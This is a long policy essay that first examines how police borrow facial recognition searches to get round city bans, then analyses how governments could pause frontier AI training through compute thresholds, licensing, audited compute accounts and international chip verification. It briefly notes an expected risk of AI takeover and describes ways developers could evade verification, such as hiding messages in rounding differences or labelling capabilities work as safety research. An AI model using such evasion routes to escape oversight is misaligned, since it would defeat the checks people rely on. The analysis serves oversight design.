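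In June 2025, a judge dismissed the prosecution, *People v. Zuhdi A.*, because prosecutors had not met disclosure and speedy-trial requirements. Prosecutors in New York have a limited time to get ready for trial, and they must give the defence their evidence before they can validly declare that they are ready. If the disclosure is inadequate, the declaration may not count, and the time can run out. The dismissal did not rest on a finding that the fire marshal's search was illegal, so the word "unlawful" in Biometric Update's headline goes further than the ruling. The decision would be little help to a defendant if prosecutors disclosed a similar search fully and on time.

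The Legal Aid Society, the city's largest group of public defenders, had already spoken publicly about the practice. *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society* (2025), given to the City Council four months before the dismissal, described a case in which the fire department had used Clearview. In August 2025 the society asked the police inspector general to investigate. In its press release (Legal Aid Society, 2025), it accused the fire department of acting as a proxy for the police, using driver's licence photographs as well as Clearview.

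The Legal Aid Society's letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), also describes a search that stayed inside the police department. The main facial recognition unit found no match for a photograph, and the Intelligence Division then produced one. If a detective goes to another unit with different tools or looser practices after a "no match", the first unit's safeguards have little effect. The society has also sued the fire department for records, according to its *LAS Demands Ban on NYPD's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

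### What the inspector general found in 2026

The city Department of Investigation's inspector general for the NYPD published a report on 17 November 2026. It found that the police largely comply with the POST Act but that their facial recognition work has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A police spokesperson said the department was reviewing the report.

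Most of the published figures come at second or third hand from CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) says that the main unit, the Facial Identification Section, ran about 26,000 searches in 2025. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published five days earlier, attributes the same 26,000 to the Intelligence Division. Both articles say that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without the supervisor's review that policy requires. CaraComp's headline figure of 8,700 unreviewed searches is a third of 26,000, so it is wrong if the main unit ran those searches, because the missing reviews were in the Intelligence Division.

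Investigators also found that officers had violated department policy by searching with public photographs of well-known people instead of photographs of the suspect. The software then looks for people who resemble the well-known person, so any resemblance to the suspect depends on the officer's judgement. The Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations.

*Biometrics* also mentions nearly 100 department-approved requests in 2025 to US Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, to search outside photo collections. Detectives therefore had an official way to borrow searches beyond the arrest gallery. The count of approved requests would not include informal favours, such as one from a fire marshal.

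Older NYPD records contain another possible case. CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'* says officers worked with the US Marshals Service, a federal agency, to hire a facial recognition firm to watch a private social media account, apparently against policy. This is much weaker evidence than the fire marshal case, because CounterVortex is a small activist site and its short article omits what the officers were investigating and who approved the work.

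### A federal app for local police

The Department of Homeland Security now plans to give local police the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use, according to a department document that NPR reported on in June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). Some local forces already have access. An officer with the app would not have to ask a federal agency or anyone else to run a search.

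Cities did not write their bans with federal facial recognition apps in mind. San Francisco's ban seems to cover such an app, but an officer who has it on a federal phone could argue that the ban's wording about city-issued software and devices allows its use. Pittsburgh's ban exempts other governments' technology, so it would allow the app. Minneapolis forbids staff to use information from facial recognition, no matter who supplies the phone.

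A city can still tell its police to refuse the app. The federal government can offer local officers a tool, but under the US Constitution it generally cannot order a city to use its police for a federal programme. The city would find it harder to detect officers who used the app anyway. If the federal department keeps the search log, a city auditor would have to ask the department for it, and the department would have little reason to help a city enforce a rule against its own app.

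### The clause that would close each route

The routes differ in how much better drafting could do about them.

| Route | Where it appears | Clause that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a neighbouring force or a fusion centre to run a photograph | Austin; San Francisco's five requests | A ban on requesting searches and on using the results; both cities already ban outside information |
| Sending a bulletin to agencies that search every face they receive | San Francisco, 2020 | A duty to state on each bulletin that the police cannot accept facial recognition matches, and to discard any that arrive |
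| Asking another department of the same city | New York | A citywide ban that binds every department, in place of a police policy |
| Searching a state system | Pittsburgh | Removal of the exemption for other governments' technology |
| Taking a match from a business | Allowed in Madison and Northampton, according to their police | A ban on using results from any outside source, or a ban on private use like Portland's |
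| Using an app that a federal agency supplies | Planned for local police in 2026 | A ban on access and use that applies to any device, whoever issued it |

In Pittsburgh, the council would only have to delete a sentence. Searches like the fire marshal's are harder to prevent, because a citywide ban would also stop the fire department from using Clearview, which it may want for arson cases. A narrower rule could let fire marshals keep the software but forbid them to run searches for the police.

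New wording would have changed little in Austin. Officers there were already barred from using outside results, and they could have asked the city manager to apply an emergency exception. They needed a reason to expect that they would be caught and face consequences. San Francisco's ban prohibited its officers' requests just as plainly, and the city imposed no penalty even after the department admitted to them. Regular checks of officers' email, and discipline that a council could confirm without naming anyone, would do more to stop such requests than rewording the ban.

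### How breaches come to light

Each of these cases came to light in a way that would have missed most of the others. The Austin searches were discovered because officers made their requests by email, and a newspaper could ask for the emails. If the officers had phoned Leander instead, the newspaper would have found nothing. Even written records can take years to obtain. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records Might Land Commissioner Tisch* (Pinto, 2026) describes years of delays, appeals, denials and litigation over NYPD surveillance documents, with the police commissioner now at risk of being held in contempt of court.

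San Francisco's five requests became known because the surveillance ordinance requires the police to report on their use of surveillance technology. The law partly worked as intended, in that the department reported its own officers' breaches to the Board, but the public did not learn of them until 2024, after Hofer had passed the document to The Washington Post. This kind of reporting depends on the department knowing what its officers did and being willing to write it down. Austin's police said they had never authorised the Leander searches, and they could not have reported any they did not know about.

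A search comes to light in a criminal case only if it leads to a charge and the defence finds out how police got the name, which often never happens. Police treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence, so prosecutors in most places do not have to tell the defendant about it, defence lawyers, prosecutors and judges told MacMillan. Police reports rarely mention it. In Jacksonville, Florida, police used facial recognition to identify a man accused of selling $50 worth of cocaine and left it out of their report, according to The Markup. Many defendants also plead guilty before anyone examines how the investigation began. Boudin told MacMillan that he had been wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on information police had obtained in breach of San Francisco's ban. If a district attorney could not be sure which cases those were, a public defender with a heavy caseload will have more trouble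 identifying them.

Audits can find searches that never led to an arrest. New York has an inspector general for its police, but many smaller cities have nobody with similar access. Audits also depend on the records that a department keeps, and record keeping was one of the weaknesses in New York.

The known counts, 13 results in Austin and five requests in San Francisco, are minimums because they come from one set of emails and one official list. They are still small compared with ordinary use in a city without a ban. If New York's police ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, the same rate per resident would have given Austin, with just under a million people, roughly 5,000 searches over the 20 months or so covered by its count. The real number of borrowed searches could be twenty times the known one and still be far below that. The comparison is crude, since New York's police may use the technology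 unusually often and Austin's might never have used it as much. But it suggests that most officers in Austin did not simply ignore the ban.

### The case for outside help

Police who defend outside matches usually point to the crime they are trying to solve. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," Sena told The Markup. He made the same point to MacMillan, using the example of a murder suspect. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, argued that police needed facial recognition for events like the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In New York, the police credit the technology with helping to close serious violent cases, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition* (2025).

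This argument is strong. San Francisco's officers were looking for people who had robbed or stabbed someone, and a detective with a victim in hospital and a clear photograph will find it hard to accept that their own department may not run a face search that the neighbouring town is allowed to run. The ban also binds only the city, and Sena is right that San Francisco's supervisors cannot tell a regional centre what to do with a photograph.

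It is less clear how many crimes the borrowed searches solved. San Francisco's five requests produced nothing. In the 2020 gun case, the police said that officers had recognised the suspect before the match came in. The Austin searches did produce suspects, but nobody has worked out how many of them detectives would have found anyway. Officers also borrow searches for lesser crimes, such as the rock-throwing in New York, which was charged as a misdemeanour.

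ACLU lawyers reply that an exception for serious cases will spread to other cases. "If you create a carve-out for the cops, they will take it," said Mohammad Tajsar of the ACLU of Southern California. Crockford worried that police who are allowed to accept outside results will come to ignore the rest of the ban. Another objection is that a council that bans facial recognition because it is less accurate for people of colour gains little if its police use results from a neighbouring town, where the same software makes the same mistakes.

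Austin offers some evidence on this dispute because its ban already had an exception for imminent danger. An officer with an urgent case could have asked the city manager, who would have approved or refused the search and could have kept a record. The department says no city official authorised the Leander searches, so the officers evidently did not use the exception. Some cases may not have been urgent enough to qualify, and some officers may not have known about it. Either way, the lack of a lawful option in emergencies does not explain the searches. The police argument is a reason for a council to write a workable exception or repeal the ban openly, but it is a poor excuse for officers who bypass both the ban and its exception.

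### Bans that governments later loosened

Some governments have loosened their bans. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a later statute authorised it. The following year it passed a statute that has let local police run searches for listed purposes since July 2022. The software must be at least 98 per cent accurate in federal testing, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

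New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council voted to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. In Massachusetts, Governor Baker would not sign a statewide restriction on facial recognition until legislators agreed to exceptions.

New Orleans police did not fully report their use of facial recognition even after the city replaced its ban with a permit system. Such a system can bring searches into the open, since officers have less reason to hide lawful ones. The 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects in violent crimes and required the police to report their searches to the city council. In May 2025, The Washington Post reported that the police had for about two years been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned the faces of passers-by for people on a watch list. The police had left the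 resulting arrests out of their reports to the council. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had paused the alerts that April.

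## What would a government have to control to pause frontier training?

A government that wants to pause frontier training has to find out what private companies are doing inside their own data centres, whereas a city that suspects its police of breaking a facial recognition ban can search its own email. The government could try to control anything a developer needs, including researchers, data, software and chips, but most detailed proposals focus on chips.

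### Why the proposals act on chips

Chips are easier to control than ideas, which researchers carry in their heads, or data and code, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that sits in one place and draws power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) sets out the standard argument for controlling compute, which is that outsiders can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, it comes in measurable amounts, and very few companies make the chips. A United Nations brief on verification (2025) adds that inspectors could measure compute by operations per second, by memory or by how devices connect. It also warns that compute is politically contested, because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

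A government that pauses training at home would have to watch only the few companies that can afford very large clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these chips to the companies that own them. Chip production also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

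Regulators can also use compute to assess a training run before it starts, because the developer already knows how many chips it plans to use and for how long. Nobody can measure at that stage what the model will be able to do. A regulator can test whether a finished model is able to write malware, but by then someone could steal it.

LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California advisory group that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that compute meets these criteria best "even if it is imperfect". According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of how much risk a system poses, even where no statute mentions compute.

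### What a count of training compute misses

Training compute correlates only loosely with risk. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, and describes models of this size as near the frontier in late 2025. Both used at most a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet both are better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold allows increasingly capable models. LawAI therefore calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

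A second gap is post-training. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. This post-training can add a great deal of ability with much less compute. If a rule counted only pretraining, a company could obey it and keep improving its existing model. MIRI's agreement separately bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, however little compute it takes. That rule is closer to the actual worry, but a developer may not know whether a change will increase capability until after making it.

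A finished model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, but this inference doesn't add to the training compute total. Inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt thousands of problems, and the software then trains it on the results. A company could make a training run look smaller by leaving out the compute used for those attempts.

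Companies can also use finished models to do AI research, and better algorithms would keep raising capability after large training runs had stopped. MIRI's agreement would restrict some research for this reason.

### Four proposals and their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set thresholds for the size of training runs. MIRI's limit is the strictest. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set theirs ten times higher. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and *A Narrow Path* would both allow runs up to a thousand times MIRI's limit, but would require licences well below that level.

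| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lower level | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP | Monitored sites for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence from 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second; ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence from 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second; ban above 10²⁰ |

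Developers seldom publish the compute behind their largest models, so comparisons with the current frontier rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was then the largest public estimate. That is 500 times MIRI's limit and 50 times that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, but only half of 10²⁷. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore have stopped nobody in mid-2025. The biggest runs of late 2026 are probably larger, so the ban would matter more now. If Microsoft's Atlanta site can do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, as Lee estimated, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over two months.

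Dividing a run's total FLOP by its cluster's speed gives the time it takes. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation (the share of that speed that a run achieves), the times are:

| Cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
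| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A stricter ban would oblige a government to watch more sites and deal with more owners, because a developer could break it with fewer chips. If runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, as Epoch AI thinks, a developer would need roughly 110,000 H100s to break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 1,100 to break one at 10²⁵, and about 110 to break MIRI's. At MIRI's 2025 price, 110 H100s cost between three and four million dollars, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

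MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is well below 110, but it is less effective at enforcing the lower compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, where approval becomes required, and 10²³ FLOP in six months, where MIRI would ban post-training. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break either rule while staying within the chip limit.

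In Miotti and colleagues' proposal, the limit on computing speed may matter more than the threshold for total training compute. The speed limit is 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s. If it applies to the cluster that trains the model, the largest legal cluster would reach only about 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, a tenth of the threshold. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so the largest legal cluster would come close to 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

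These figures depend on the number format the chips use. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the times in the table. Anyone who drafts a threshold has to say whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

### How a domestic licence would work

A licence gives a government more choice than a ban, because officials can allow one run, refuse another and attach terms to a third. The United States has no licence for training, but proposals for one have enough in common to show how it might work. Suppose a company owns a cluster of 50,000 H100s and wants to use it for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

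1. **Registration.** The company tells the regulator where the cluster is, how many chips it has and of what type. At full speed it could do about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, far above the level at which Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would require a licence. Firms that rent out chips would have to check who their customers are, as banks do. Otherwise a developer could avoid registration by renting.
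2. **Application.** Before the run, the company states its planned compute, chips and dates. At 40 per cent utilisation the run should take 58 days, and an official can check that sum without understanding the model. The company would also explain the risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model.
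3. **Conditions.** The regulator could approve the run with a cap on its total compute, tighter security for the model, or tests at set points along the way. It could also limit what the company does with the result. Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build later ones.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the company's logs and power use with the licence. If the cluster works at a steady rate on the job for 116 days instead of 58, the run is probably twice the approved size. They can also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. Amodei would place outside evaluators in each company with roughly the access of an employee.
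5. **The power to stop.** The regulator orders the company to halt, and asks a court to enforce the order if it refuses. If all the chips are in one facility, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the operator can cut the power from a single point. The order also has to cover saved copies of the half-trained model, or the company could resume the run elsewhere.

The hardest decision is whether to approve the run. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls whatever the procedure, because risk assessment is still too crude. In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues suggested, as an example, limiting each company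 to 1 per cent existential risk per month. Two honest assessors' estimates of that risk could easily differ by a factor of ten. Lifland and colleagues concede that a subjective test also gives a malicious or incompetent government more room to do harm.

The investor David Sacks has objected that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) answered in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The DMV comparison is weak for frontier training, where a regulator might have a dozen applicants rather than millions. Delay could still be costly, since a company loses money every day its cluster sits idle.

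A licence also works only if the regulator knows about all the company's compute. Otherwise, a developer could submit one run for approval and do another on chips it had listed as serving customers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that approval before training therefore needs audited accounts of what every chip is doing.

### Audited accounts and a cap on research

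Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, think that a government should limit the compute a company spends on research as well as its large training runs. If a pause stopped only the large runs, company researchers could still find better methods through small experiments. These methods would accumulate into what Lifland, who works at the group, calls a "software overhang", and the first run after the pause would use them all at once. A foreign rival could also steal them during the pause.

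*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would account for its use of computing power. The company would log every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip, the time used, and the model or code involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they improve the company's models. Capabilities work would include training better models, preparing data for them, experimenting with algorithms, and safety research that also makes models more capable.

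The company would publish the shares in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The report would also list unresolved discrepancies and describe about 30 projects that the company says are not capabilities work. The auditor would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported as other work were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 96 per cent of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

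The cap on capabilities work would come after the accounts. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that uses 66 per cent of its compute for this work. Under the cap, that share falls to 20 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The company could earn money from the compute it moved to serving customers, so a cap would cost it less than switching chips off.

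In a post on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research, by a year. The estimate is rough, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use that time to agree on something more durable.

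A cap on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research does not limit the total amount of that research. If the company in the example cut its share from 66 to 15 per cent, and its total compute then grew a little more than fourfold, it would do as much capabilities work as before. A regulator that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the percentage as companies bought chips, or limit the amount directly.

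Dean and Larsen admit that their basic audit could not withstand a company determined to cheat. Such a company might do capabilities work on someone else's chips, or call the work safety research. They think further checks could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure. That figure is also their own estimate, based on argument rather than an audit of a company. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a firm with a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the law allowed. The audit would still catch a firm that went back to 66 per cent.

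Sorting the jobs is the weakest part of the plan, because Dean and Larsen cannot precisely define capabilities work. The August proposals from Lifland and colleagues partly avoided this problem. Under one option, a company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers, and perhaps another 25 per cent on research whose code and results it publishes. It could use the remaining 5 per cent however it liked. Auditors would not have to decide whether the published research was about safety. But published research can help rivals, including foreign ones, and a company might rather argue with an auditor than give away its work.

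### What American law allowed in December 2026

No U.S. federal statute requires a company to ask permission before it trains a model. The closest the United States has come was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s, but gave officials no power to refuse a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

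Federal arrangements since then have mostly been voluntary and have focused on finished models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their most advanced models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

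The government may have more power over release than these agreements suggest. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). The newsletter mentions this only in passing, which is weak evidence for so large a step. Even if the account is right, the government blocked the use of finished models without stopping a training run.

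Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports. Several would give the government real powers:

- A bipartisan House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, says it would also let the government restrict risky models.
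- The draft Great American AI Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.
- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block the release of unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes.

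None of these reported powers would let an official refuse a training run before it starts. An emergency shutdown order could be used only once a model exists, and a power to block releases would leave a company free to train a dangerous model and use it internally. Twice-yearly audits could miss a run that began and ended between visits. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, but it had not become law when she wrote in July.

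California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes part of the post-training gap. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires companies to apply for approval before training a model. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include accounts of their compute use in the framework SB 53 already requires, so that false figures would carry some legal risk.

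An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely before starting a training run above the bill's threshold. They would not have needed the state's approval to start. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Congress could also stop states from trying again. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would also override them. Amodei thinks federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal licence, neither the states nor the federal government could require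 one.

The US government may be able to order a pause with little practical preparation, as Lifland and colleagues argue, but it is unclear which existing statute would authorise one. A company that wanted to resist would question the order on those grounds. A president might try emergency or defence production powers, but the training run could finish before a court ruled on their use.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

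Without a law restricting it, a company decides when to start training. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

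No outside body ordered the delay or can enforce it, and the same was true of OpenAI's two-week pause that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reposts a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial risk to Anthropic, but the effect on AI progress looks much smaller. Lifland and his fellow forecasters modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think the model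 slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its staff have learned by then.

The forecasters expect more from another step Anthropic took, an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. They estimate that if the company kept this up for as long as AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from the group's own model and have wide margins of error.

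Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he does not present the delay as the start of a training pause. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first if others paused, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that safety needs many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement.

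## How would countries check that nobody is breaking a training pause?

A government that stops its own companies from training frontier AI will want proof that rival countries have stopped too. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: keeping newly made chips inside a monitored system, watching the chips already in it, and finding any chips outside it. The eight international proposals they compared focus on watching known chips. Seven would put inspectors in data centres, for example, but only two would cap chip production.

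The study covers only chips built for AI. It leaves open whether someone could break a pause with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

### Keeping new chips inside the system

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because almost all the processors come from TSMC, which depends on ASML for the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. No other company can yet match TSMC's scale in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

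Koopmanschap and Barten propose that authorities track each chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to its installation in a monitored data centre. Officials would normally not allow chips, or the machines that make them, to be sent outside the system. A factory would have to stop production if inspectors could not track its output.

Much of the inspectors' work would be counting chips. A standard silicon wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, and some of them are always faulty. If a factory made 10,000 wafers and reported that 30 per cent of the processors were faulty when the true figure was 25 per cent, it could hide 30,000 working chips. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the faulty processors and watching the factory destroy them. They could also compare the factory's reported output with memory sales, because each H100 needs five stacks of memory.

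Once a chip reaches its data centre, somebody has to confirm that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech and a high-tech way to do this. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and set up cameras, which governments could start doing immediately. Alternatively, the chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres from the server. This method needs no visits and need not reveal the chip's exact location. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer from somewhere else.

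Koopmanschap and Barten expect that chip tracking would work today. If it failed, governments could halt chip production altogether, because they would have to close only a handful of factories. Building a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible now. It would become more feasible if older, simpler chips were enough to break a pause, but the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

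Verifying a pause would be harder politically than technically. China also makes AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. China would want TSMC's factories inspected too, but the main ones are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan's government might accept inspectors from an international body, but it would be very reluctant to admit Chinese officials.

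### Watching the chips already in the system

Inspectors would start with ongoing physical access to the data centre. They could check the chips' serial numbers against a register, and tamper-proof cameras would show whether anyone moved a chip or changed the cabling. Power meters would measure how hard the chips were working, and sensors on the network cables how much data passed between them. These measurements wouldn't show exactly what the chips were doing, but together they would make a false account harder to maintain.

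The operator would also keep a log of every job, and inspectors would check whether the chip time unaccounted for was enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's agreement, needs about 700,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's chip-hours. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same site eight years, so inspectors who enforced that limit could accept much less complete records.

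#### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can test an operator's log by repeating some of the work it records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published to invite criticism from specialists, describes one way to do this between hostile states. An operator might say, for example, that its chips spent Tuesday answering customers' questions with an approved model. Devices called network taps would capture the data going in and out. The operator would store the data and give inspectors only a short digital fingerprint of each piece, which would no longer match if anyone altered the original.

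Later, the inspectors choose some pieces at random. A secure computer runs the approved model on the stored questions and checks that it produces the stored answers. Checking a random sample takes less computing than checking every piece. If one piece in a thousand is false, checking 3,000 will expose at least one false piece about 95 per cent of the time.

When inspectors repeat a calculation, they may not get an identical result, because chips can round the same sum slightly differently. If inspectors accept near matches, a cheat can hide messages in the small differences. Experiments reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggest that inspectors can insist on exact matches. The researchers reproduced inference to the last bit using software that imitated several Nvidia chips, so inspectors would not need the same hardware as the operator.

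Someone also has to own the computer that re-runs the calculations. A computer owned by the inspectors could leak the operator's secrets, while the operator could rig its own to approve everything. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three arrangements. The operator's computer could sit in an enclosure that the inspectors control, or the inspectors' computer could sit in one that the operator controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Such proofs still take far more computing than the calculation they check, so inspectors could request them only for a tiny sample.

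#### Checks built into the chips

A secure processor beside each AI chip could do some of the inspectors' work. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, and sit in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

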